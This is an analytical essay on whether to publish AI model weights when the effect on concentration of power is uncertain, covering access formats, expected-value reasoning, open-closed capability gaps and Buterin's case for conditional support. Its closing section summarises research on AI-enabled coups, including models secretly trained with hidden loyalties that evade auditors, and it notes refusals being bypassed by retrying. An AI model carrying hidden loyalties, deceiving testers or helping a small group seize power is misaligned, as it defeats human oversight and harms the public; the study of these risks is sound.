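# Whether to Open-Source Powerful AI When Its Effect on the Concentration of Power Is Uncertain

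## What is being decided, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them. Every developer that finishes a model therefore has to decide who else gets a copy. It can publish the weights for anyone, keep them private and sell use of the model over the internet, or give some outsiders more access than others. People commonly call the first option open-sourcing, although most models published this way don't meet programmers' definition of open source.

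Whether to publish is largely a commercial choice for ordinary software, but for a very capable AI model it may also affect who holds power. Publication could prevent a concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over economic, military or political decisions that others can no longer check. It could also give a powerful tool to the group most likely to seize such control, or to people who want to do damage for their own reasons. Nobody knows with much confidence how large these effects are, or whether publication makes a concentration of power more or less likely overall. Developers and legislators are deciding anyway, since keeping the weights private is also a decision.

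### Three questions, often run together

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI was running a new model, Kimi K3, on its own servers for customers. On 27 July it also published the model's weights, which it could have kept private. The simplest form of the question is whether a particular developer should publish a particular model that already exists. Answering it requires comparing what would happen if the developer published the weights with what would happen if it didn't, which depends on details such as what the model can do and what rivals already offer.

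A legislator must instead decide whether a rule should require or forbid publication. Such a rule covers models not yet built and developers whose levels of care vary widely, and it applies only within the legislator's jurisdiction. A good case for publishing Kimi K3 does not by itself justify requiring every developer to publish, nor does one dangerous release justify banning all releases.

Most American proposals of late 2026 stop well short of either extreme. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft of their models. In return, the companies would release open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The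 Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, wants to restrict new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive systems unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place, as Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports. The commission's proposal would limit the use of these models but not their publication, which Congress cannot undo once a Chinese company has posted them.

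The third question is whether a person should support the development of a technology only if it is open source. This question comes earliest in time, because funders and engineers choosing an employer face it before the model exists. At that stage, the alternative to an open model may be a private copy of the same model, but it may also be a model that arrives later, one that somebody else builds, or no model at all. A person can therefore answer this question differently from the question of whether to release an existing model. For example, someone might wish that nobody had built Kimi K3 and still think that Moonshot was right to publish it once it was built. Someone else might refuse to fund closed AI but prefer that a dangerous closed model stay closed.

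### What each kind of access lets an outsider do

With hosted access, people use a model through its developer's servers, either on a website or by connecting their own software through a programming interface (an API). They receive only the model's output. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developer forbids, mediates or oversees any changes to the model, and that outsiders often have little ability to audit it. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model.

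A developer can also choose who gets access to a closed model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its general product, Fable 5.2, but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to enterprise customers through a security product.

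When a model's weights are open, anyone can download it, run it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits for users. A firm can keep its data in-house, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights. But open weights also make safeguards easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

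Few people own hardware that could run Kimi K3, because its files take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of the release. But other companies can host the model, and Willison found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Kimi K3 would therefore stay on sale even if Moonshot switched off its own servers.

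The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software and a newer definition for AI, which covers training data and code as well as weights. Outsiders can use and alter a model with the weights alone, but they need the data and code to check what went into it and try to rebuild it. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative's definition asks for. However, a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

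Licences also make it harder to say how open a model is. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with writing "open weight" in its own materials, but a day later *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) called the same release open source. Licence terms bind companies that fear a lawsuit, but few others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it, and concludes that the availability of the weights matters more for governance than the legal wording.

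| Format | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted users | Send requests after passing a check | Who gets in, what the model may do, when access ends | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Hosted access for the public | Send requests, usually for a fee | Monitoring, bans, safeguards, withdrawal | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model, remove safeguards, pass on copies | Licence terms, so far as courts can enforce them | Kimi K3 |
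| Open source | All of that, and also inspect the training and try to repeat it | Very little | The Swiss national model |

"Release" from here on means publication of the weights. "Withholding" means keeping them private, whether or not the developer sells hosted access.

### Expected value and marginal effect

A common way to compare choices with uncertain results is by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a released model brings benefits worth 100 units, and that after the release there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack that does 1,000 units of harm.

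Expected value of release = 100 − (0.05 × 1,000) = 50

The result is positive, but it does not yet favour release, because withholding also has an expected value. Through hosted access, paying customers would still get much of the benefit, say 70 units. Attackers would still have substitutes, meaning other routes to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, their own work or theft. Suppose the chance of an attack without the release is 4 per cent.

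Expected value of withholding = 70 − (0.04 × 1,000) = 30

The marginal effect of the release is the difference it makes compared with what people could do without it. Here that is 50 − 30 = +20, so releasing is the better option.

Now suppose that no rival offers anything comparable, so the chance of an attack without the release is only 1 per cent. Releasing the model is still worth 50, because it is as useful and as dangerous as before, but withholding it is now worth 70 − 10 = 60. The marginal effect of release therefore falls to −10, and withholding becomes the better choice. With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when the chance of an attack without the release is 2 per cent. Much of the argument over real models is about how high that chance is.

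The arithmetic also assumes that a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 50. People who think some losses are too grave or too permanent to average this way will want a different rule.

### The quantities nobody can yet fill in

For a real model the invented numbers have to give way to estimates of at least five things.

One effect is on the speed of AI progress. Published weights may speed it up by letting people do research with a large model they could never afford to train. CSET also describes a way publication could slow progress. If customers take the free model, developers earn less and have less reason to invest in the next one. Whether faster progress is good depends on how well society copes with the results. Two other effects are the benefits to users beyond what hosted access already gives them, and the misuse beyond what substitutes already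 allow. We know the first is good and the second is bad, but their sizes are in dispute.

The effect on concentration of power is harder to judge, because it is unclear even whether a release would increase or reduce it. A release may free thousands of firms from dependence on a few suppliers, but the firms and states with the most computing power can also download the model, and they may benefit more than anyone else.

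Publishing a model is irreversible, which changes how the other estimates should be weighed. A developer that withholds a model this year can still publish it next year, but it cannot take the copies back once it has published. Uncertainty therefore makes waiting valuable, and economists call this option value. People also lose something by waiting, and some of those losses may be permanent too.

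People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether to open-source a model. CSET's analysis lists five priorities a policymaker might hold, including research, national security and a balanced distribution of power in industry, and the same release looks better under some than under others. People may also disagree because they are considering different time frames, since some who support publishing today's models would oppose publishing later, more capable ones.

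In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, tried to weigh the marginal risks of open weights against their marginal benefits and could not say which were larger. Models were changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from current capabilities, according to its *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*. The NTIA said that openness generally increases both risks and benefits. It left open how much published weights lower the barrier to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether they help cyber attack more than cyber defence.

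### Open and closed models in late 2026

How much a release adds depends heavily on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this open-closed lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points, so on this measure open models have not been catching up. Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

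The lag appears longer for cyber attack skills. AISI tested two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. On short tasks that test single skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when new. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show that the lag has grown again.

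Four months may be a low estimate. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

Figures from Amazon (2026) fit the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon had kept private, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6. Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, scored 65.4 on the private tasks, the highest of the open models. That ranking deserves some suspicion because Amazon was testing its own product. The gap between the open and closed models is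 more credible because it doesn't help Amazon promote Ergo.

The release of Kimi K3 made the lag a political matter. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest known open-weight model, and it scored just below the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Its release prompted an open letter against restrictions on open weights, which Anthropic declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. AISI had not yet tested K3 when it published its estimate.

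Hedlin (2026) wrote in September, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. The field has since broadened a little. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral published Large 4 in early November. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Meta and Nvidia also publish weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer their newest flagships only as hosted models.

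Qwen4-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is also closed, although Alibaba is among the best-known publishers of open weights. Google and OpenAI have published smaller models while keeping their best ones private. A company's reputation for openness is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with its next model. American oversight has so far focused on closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but as of August it reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

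## The case for supporting a technology only if it is open source

People who fund or work on a technology before it exists can attach conditions to their help. In *"I support it only if it's open source" should be a more common viewpoint* (August 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues that more of them should insist on openness. He presents this condition as a middle option between pushing a technology forward and leaving things as they are. Most of his examples come from biotechnology and consumer products, and he says little about AI, so it isn't obvious that the argument applies there.

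### Who gets the technology, and on what terms

Buterin starts with a common fear among critics of new technology, that only the rich and powerful will get it. He quotes a researcher, Tuljapurkar, who expected wealthy countries to keep life extension to themselves and warned of "permanent global underclasses" elsewhere. Critics of human genetic enhancement similarly worry that only rich parents will have access to it. Buterin separates this fear from the complaint that manufacturers use products against their own customers, for instance by collecting data on them or making it hard to switch to a competitor. A smart car's maker could spy on its customers even if everyone could afford the car.

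He only partly shares the fear. He expects life extension to become cheap quickly, and if the only options were to "go further" or stay put, he would go further with almost everything. His exceptions include weapons, superintelligent AI and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. So he is mostly arguing on behalf of people who are more pessimistic than he is. He does agree with them about smart-home devices, because he doesn't think talking to a light bulb is worth streaming his private life to Google or Apple.

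Buterin thinks openness could speed progress up or slow it down, and he is more interested in its other effects. Anyone in any country can use a published design. They still have to pay for each physical unit, but he argues that proprietary products, such as pharmaceuticals, are often expensive because development costs keep competitors out, even though each extra unit costs little to make. A published design also lets people become producers and gain skills that a free finished product would not give them.

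Outsiders can check that an open-source product is what the seller claims, and look for hidden harms. Buterin thinks open safety testing of biotechnology may be more honest than a company assuring a compliant regulator that its own product is safe. If a manufacturer goes bankrupt or tries to remove features remotely, customers can keep an open-source product working or pay somebody else to do so.

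In a later essay, *Vitalik: Decentralization does not lose commerciality*, Buterin (2026) explains why he expects closed technology to concentrate power. If one party has twice another's resources, economies of scale let it make more than twice the progress, so a lead of 2 to 1 may be 2.02 to 1 a year later and keep widening. Ideas used to spread when workers changed employers and rivals took products apart, which slowed this down. Companies can now sell software and hardware that customers can use but not inspect or modify, which stops much of that spread. Openness would restore it, provided those who are behind can use what they receive. That is easier with the recipe for a drug than with a model like Kimi K3, which few people have the hardware to run.

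Buterin thinks an open-only approach has more uncertain results than the alternatives, both in how much progress it brings and in how much concentration of power it prevents. Even so, he judges that "on average it's a good deal in a large variety of situations." This is a claim about expected value, but he gives no probabilities.

### Misuse, and the trouble with gatekeepers

Giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality, but Buterin says it would almost certainly kill billions of people. He also describes a milder problem, in which everyone gets plastic surgery to outdo each other and society ends up no better off. He places many technologies, including much of biotechnology, between these cases. For the dangerous ones, the natural alternative to openness is a trusted gatekeeper that permits good uses and blocks bad ones. Buterin accepts the argument for gatekeepers as valid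 but doubts that trustworthy ones exist, especially since many of the riskiest uses are military.

Buterin's main example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. Officials misled the world about it, and even a 1990 memo to Gorbachev was incomplete. Buterin adds that national governments will usually control the gatekeepers, and that no powerful body is responsible for ensuring equal access between countries. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) raises a similar doubt about the leading AI companies. He says that "good intentions are not a governance system," though he calls many of the companies' leaders thoughtful and serious.

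The Soviet Union should not have published its work on smallpox, and Buterin does not claim that it should have. He advises people who would accept a technology only under central control to consider not developing it at all and funding safer alternatives instead. If they are worried about who will gain power from it, he suggests they consider developing it in the open. But a decision not to develop a technology also has to be enforced, and the Soviet weapons programme was already illegal, so the example counts against bans as well as central control.

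It matters, then, whether a technology is more like a cure or a weapon, and an open-source licence cannot allow helpful uses while forbidding harmful ones. *Copyleft licenses are not “restrictive”* (DeVault, 2024) quotes the clause of the Open Source Definition that forbids a licence from ruling out any field of use, with genetic research as one of its examples. A licence that let a laboratory make medicines but not pathogens would therefore not be open source. DeVault also recalls that IBM asked for and received an exemption from a software licence's requirement that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

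Buterin would rely on the law to prevent misuse. He favours open research into geoengineering, for example, because publishing the methods doesn't entitle anyone to redirect rivers or spray chemicals into the atmosphere. Such acts are easy to detect, so countries can enforce agreements about them. Misuse of a downloaded AI model is much harder to detect, because a person can retrain the model and run it on private machines. Buterin's reasoning is therefore weaker for AI, even if he is right about geoengineering.

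### When the condition is worth imposing

Buterin gives no formula for his argument. The one below is a reconstruction, and all its numbers are illustrative.

Let V be the expected value of the technology if its developer keeps it closed, compared with a world without it. V includes the risk that the closed technology concentrates power. Let D be the change in expected value from making the technology open, so that an open version is worth V + D. D combines all the effects of openness, including misuse, and may be negative.

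Someone who supports the technology unconditionally gets the closed version, worth V. Someone who supports it only if it is open might get any of these results:

- With probability q, the developer agrees and makes the technology open, which is worth V + D.
- With probability r, the project fails for lack of support and nobody builds the technology, which is worth 0.
- Otherwise, the developer finds other support and builds it closed, which is worth V.

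Expected value of conditional support = q(V + D) + (r × 0) + (1 − q − r)V = V + qD − rV

The supporter gains D if the condition works, which has probability q, and loses V if the condition stops the project, which has probability r. Conditional support is therefore better than unconditional support when qD is greater than rV.

Suppose D = 5, q = 0.3 and r = 0.2. If V, the value of the closed technology, is 2, the condition brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it is worth imposing. If V is 20, the gain is still 1.5 but the loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the supporter should drop the condition. The two policies are equally good when V is 7.5.

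A pessimist may prefer to oppose the technology outright. Suppose opposition stops it 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as conditional support does, and the developer otherwise builds it closed. The expected value of opposition is then 0.6V.

| Value of the closed technology (V) | Unconditional support | Conditional support | Outright opposition | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −6.5 | −6 | Opposition |
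| −2 | −2 | −0.1 | −1.2 | Conditional support |
| 2 | 2 | 3.1 | 1.2 | Conditional support |
| 20 | 20 | 17.5 | 12 | Unconditional support |

With these numbers, conditional support is the best choice whenever the technology's expected value, V, lies between −7.5 and 7.5. When V is near zero, insisting on open source risks little, because the world loses little if the project fails. The potential loss is much greater when V is large and positive. When V is very negative, a supporter does better by trying to stop the technology than by trying to improve it.

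Much of Buterin's position fits this pattern. A talking light bulb is worth about nothing to him, so he loses little by insisting that it be open. He also concedes that in many cases these concerns matter less than the "extreme value" of making technology go faster. However, he counts much longer and healthier lives among the great benefits of technology, so V is very large for life extension. Life extension, his leading example, is therefore a poor candidate for the open-source condition by his own valuation, although it may suit the more sceptical reader he has in mind.

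The formula may also overstate the loss from imposing the condition, because a project that loses support may only be delayed. If the delay reduced the technology's value by a tenth, the expected loss at V = 20 would fall from 4 to 0.4, and the condition would again be worth imposing. With life extension, though, people who die before the treatment arrives lose its entire benefit.

The wider uncertainty Buterin describes does not change this calculation if the average stays the same. If openness is equally likely to add 15 or subtract 5, D is still 5 on average, and the expected gain from the condition is still 1.5.

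If D is negative on average, the condition is pointless, because persuading the developer to open-source the technology makes it worse. The condition could still do some good by stopping a harmful project, but outright opposition would stop such projects more often.

### Whether anyone will pay, and whether the threat will work

One objection is that nobody will fund a technology they have to give away, which would mean a high r in the formula. If every developer that refused to open its technology also failed without the supporter, r would be 0.7, and the break-even value of V would drop from 7.5 to about 2.1. Supporters of free software have faced this problem. Many of them favour copyleft licences, which let people modify and redistribute a program only if they publish their version on the same terms. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported an advocate's complaint that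 less copyleft software was being produced and that developers said they could not get funding for it.

Other people do pay for open technology, some because companies have no commercial reason to build it. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in far northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The Swiss consortium trained its open national model on public supercomputers. Neither case shows that public funding would cover a frontier model, which costs far more to train.

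Companies also pay for free software when it raises their profits elsewhere. According to Muni Town's *Open Source Power*, the owners of large data centres like software to be free because customers then spend more on the computers that run it. This makes the funding problem less serious. But the companies most willing to fund an open technology may be the ones whose power the supporter wanted to limit, and if openness strengthens a few owners of hardware, D is smaller and perhaps negative.

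Governments could encourage openness without threatening to stop a project. In his later essay, Buterin suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with the tax falling to zero for companies that share their technology. A company that preferred to stay closed could pay the tax and continue. This could raise q while keeping r low, as the condition requires, although someone would have to measure how proprietary a product is.

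Another objection is that the developer won't care, since one engineer who turns down a job barely changes what an AI company does. But having little influence does not by itself defeat the argument, because it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. If the engineer had a thousandth of the influence assumed above, the condition would bring a gain of 0.0015 against a loss of 0.0004 at V = 2. The condition would still be worthwhile for the world, though for the engineer a lost salary could easily outweigh such a small benefit.

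The ratio of q to r matters more. If V and D are both positive, the condition is worthwhile only if q ÷ r is greater than V ÷ D. If V is 20 and D is 5, the threat must be more than four times as likely to open the technology as to kill it. That is plausible when the supporter has something the developer badly wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. A copyleft licence works this way, since its author offers code only to people who will share their changes. The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025) reported Buterin's move from permissive licences to copyleft a month before his essay on conditional support. But a company that dislikes the terms can use permissively licensed code instead, if suitable code exists.

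An organisation has more control over its own work than over other people's. The Ethereum Foundation requires openness, privacy, security and censorship resistance in all its development priorities, and it can decline to work on anything closed. A donor who wants an AI company to publish its next model, however, has to get the company to change its plans.

A developer might also accept support and later decide against open-sourcing the technology. Meta was long a large backer of open models, but in July 2025 its chief executive wrote that, because of the risks of superintelligence, the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Supporters who want to rely on a promise of openness should therefore get it in a binding contract.

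Zuckerberg's caution also suggests a problem with multiplying an average q by an average D. Doing so assumes that developers are as willing to open the technologies where openness matters most as those where it matters least, and they may well be less willing. Suppose half of all technologies have D = 9 and a 10 per cent chance of opening under pressure, while the other half have D = 1 and a 50 per cent chance. The averages are still D = 5 and q = 0.3, but the expected gain is only 0.7, less than half of the 1.5 calculated above, because the technologies where openness matters most are the least likely to be opened.

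### Openness as a focal point

The condition is more likely to work if many people impose it. An AI company can replace one engineer or funder, but it would struggle if most of the people it wanted to hire asked for the same thing. People need a way to settle on a shared demand without negotiating it, and Buterin thinks openness can serve as that demand. He calls it "the strongest possible Schelling point" for developing technology with less risk of concentrating wealth, power and information. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose without arranging it because each expects the others to choose it too.

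Buterin accepts that people could try to design cleverer institutions to separate a technology's good uses from its bad ones, but he expects a guarantee that the public can easily understand to last better. This is a reasonable argument for a simple rule over an ideal one, because supporters can usually tell within minutes whether a program's source code is available, while they can disagree for years about whether a gatekeeper is fair.

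This rule is harder to apply to AI, because many models that people call open source are released only as weights. Whittaker (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, objects that people assume AI inherits the virtues of open-source software, when those virtues "do not cleanly map on to AI." She accepts smaller benefits, such as keeping confidential data in-house, but disputes the larger promise that open-source AI will spread power.

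Buterin's own standard requires more than publishing the weights. He says open source should ideally include the process developers used to arrive at the product and choose its parameters, because outsiders need this to verify what they are getting. A supporter applying that standard would have rejected all sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined, since none came with the full data recipe.

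A movement that demands open AI must therefore choose between a weak condition that several developers already meet and a strong one that should add more value but that very few would accept. The strong condition can be met. Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, argues that researchers can build a truly open language model, and that the field made much of its earlier progress by sharing data, code and benchmarks. But until supporters agree on which condition they mean, a developer can satisfy one group's demand for openness while ignoring another's, which makes openness much less effective as a focal point.

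### What the condition means for AI

Buterin's essay names superintelligence among the few technologies he would not push forward, so it should not be read as a case for publishing superintelligent AI. Elsewhere he has asked for something more modest. CoinGape's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin advocates open source AI* reported his view that nobody should rush to build superintelligence, and that open models running on consumer hardware could counterbalance the power of corporations and militaries. According to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he favors "a positive direction" for AI development over "undifferentiated acceleration".

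Buterin has also criticised the plan for laboratories that prioritise safety to gain a lead over developers they trust less, then push for a worldwide halt. He objects that such a closed race could centralise decisions about advanced AI and deepen mistrust among the competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He would prefer broader access to open-weight models and more investment in defence.

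Others who fear a monopoly on AI want technology to develop faster. Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, debated Buterin on a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to MEXC's summary of the debate, *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon holds that broad technological acceleration is the best protection against monopoly. Someone who agrees with him will put a high value on any AI project that adds to the acceleration, and will be reluctant to risk it by insisting that it be open source.

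For people less sure that powerful AI is good, V may be close to zero, so the condition seems to give up little. But V can be near zero either because little is at stake, as with the light bulb, or because very large benefits and harms almost cancel out. Suppose a closed AI system is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 96 units of harm. Its expected value is 2, the same as a mildly useful gadget's. D would be 9.8 if openness cut the chance of harm from 50 to 45 per cent, and −9.8 if openness raised it to 55 per cent. Because such a small change in the odds can outweigh everything else in the calculation, a supporter needs good reason to believe that openness makes a lasting concentration of power less likely before attaching the condition to powerful AI.

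## What concentration of power means and how AI could bring it about

If small changes in the odds of a lasting concentration of power can settle the argument about openness, it matters what "concentration of power" means. People who warn about concentration in AI may mean any of four things, and a policy that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

The mildest form of concentrated power is a concentrated market, in which a few companies make most of the sales. The London policy institute Chatham House complained in 2024 that most customers for AI services were paying one of several providers and, indirectly, an even smaller set of cloud companies. It wanted governments to treat decentralising AI as a goal comparable to antitrust policy. A dominant seller can overcharge people, but it is far from ruling them, because it still pays taxes, obeys court orders and may lose its customers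 to a better product. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns even 1 per cent of world GDP.

A company can also have exclusive use of the most capable systems, with or without a large market share. A laboratory that reserved its best model for its own staff, for example, would earn nothing from selling that model. Another company might dominate sales with a model that several rivals could match.

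Political control by a small group requires neither. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, and its leaders did not need AI to consolidate power.

The fourth possibility is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. Both a global dictatorship and a world federation that answered to billions of voters would be singletons. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the formation of a singleton from the capture of the future by a small group, and notes that someone could want the first while opposing the second. One reason to want a singleton is that attack may turn out to be much cheaper than defence. Suppose anyone could cheaply engineer an organism that devastates the natural environment,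 and nobody could afford protection against it. In a world of many independent powers, somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident or in a war, whereas a singleton might be able to prevent this.

Power can also be concentrated without a singleton. A small group could take permanent control of one country while rival powers survived elsewhere, and that would still be a concentration of power in the sense used here. A singleton counts only if it answers to few people. Monopolies and exclusive models matter mainly as ways for a small group to gain this kind of control.

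### Why a coup needs cooperation

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could seize a state. Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the report. They focus on future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They start with what makes coups difficult now.

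In the podcast interview *46* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson explained this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the senior generals support it. If nobody objects, most soldiers go along and the coup does succeed. A minority of the army can win this way even when most soldiers prefer the old government, because finding out what the others think is dangerous.

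The new rulers then need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was widespread. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one by one, as in Hungary, also depend on officials to carry out their orders.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

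### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

AI could remove this obstacle by fully replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs. In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that AI that only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs doesn't have the same effect, because the leader still needs them.

Suppose a country in a tense stand-off with a rival hurries to deploy combat robots. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which should come first. He then begins to ignore the courts and the legislature, and when protesters fill the streets, he has the robots disperse them, an order human soldiers might have refused. A general strike doesn't stop him either, because AI can do the strikers' work.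 Once he is secure, he can replace his own supporters as well.

He can do most of this openly, and some of it may be legal. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would go against the intention of the American constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text rules it out. Davidson also suggested that it might be enough for 10 per cent of the army's AI systems to be loyal if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Publishing the model's weights would not help much, since the government would still choose the software that runs on its robots.

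Authoritarian leaders have the fewest steps left to take to concentrate power. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk because their leaders have already completed at least the first half of these steps, and AI would mainly make their existing control permanent. Foreign companies could refuse to sell them advanced systems, but he expects this only to delay the problem, since China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell access to other autocracies. With the best Chinese models only months behind the American ones in 2026, the delay might be short.

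### Hidden loyalties

The chief executive of an AI company has no legal claim to command an army, so a plot from inside a company would have to rely on deception. Forethought describes how it might work:

1. The executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey him.
2. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, so that it behaves normally until he gives an order.
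3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, including the systems that design military equipment.
4. The armed forces test what they are buying and find nothing, because the company knows far more about its AI than the auditors do.
5. He orders the deployed systems to seize power.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But when the report appeared in April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to detect, and training it into a prominent model took so much technical work that a company could hardly have done so unnoticed.

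Davidson himself sees serious obstacles. A company might fool every tester now but be caught five years later by a new test on a stored copy of the model. Armies would also use hundreds of different AI systems in combination, and controlling all of them through one hidden loyalty might be impossible. Military security staff already look for foreign sabotage and could find domestic sabotage in the process.

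Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised another difficulty. An executive who knows that his AI can hide its loyalties has reason to fear that it is also hiding its own goals. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy the model widely has already accepted that risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to deploy his model faster than rivals deploy theirs, and that a company worried about its AI's real goals would hesitate to do so. A reckless executive might go ahead anyway, take power, and later lose it to the AI.

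Hidden loyalties seem the least certain of the report's three mechanisms, because they require one developer to be better at hiding them than everyone else is at detecting them. A second developer of similar ability could audit the first one's models. An executive coup doesn't depend on concealment, because the president's orders to his robots are not secret.

### Exclusive access to decisive capabilities

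A group whose AI is far better than everyone else's may not need to corrupt anybody else's systems. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. The few people directing these copies might use them to hack the army's robots, plan an unbeatable election campaign, or design weapons and build them in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm.

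The report predicts that access to the best AI systems will narrow in two ways. First, fewer organisations may be able to compete, because training costs keep rising, a government merges the leading projects for security reasons, or the first developer to automate AI research improves its models too quickly for rivals to catch up. Second, most researchers within each organisation could lose access to the best systems once AI does their work, while the chief executive keeps access.

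The number of leading AI developers has not obviously shrunk so far, and even open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. At the current rate of progress, a four-month lead is probably not enough to overthrow a government. It might be enough if automated research produced years of progress in that time, and disagreement about this mechanism is mainly about whether it would. Publishing weights could reduce such a lead, but only if the leader's own model were among those published.

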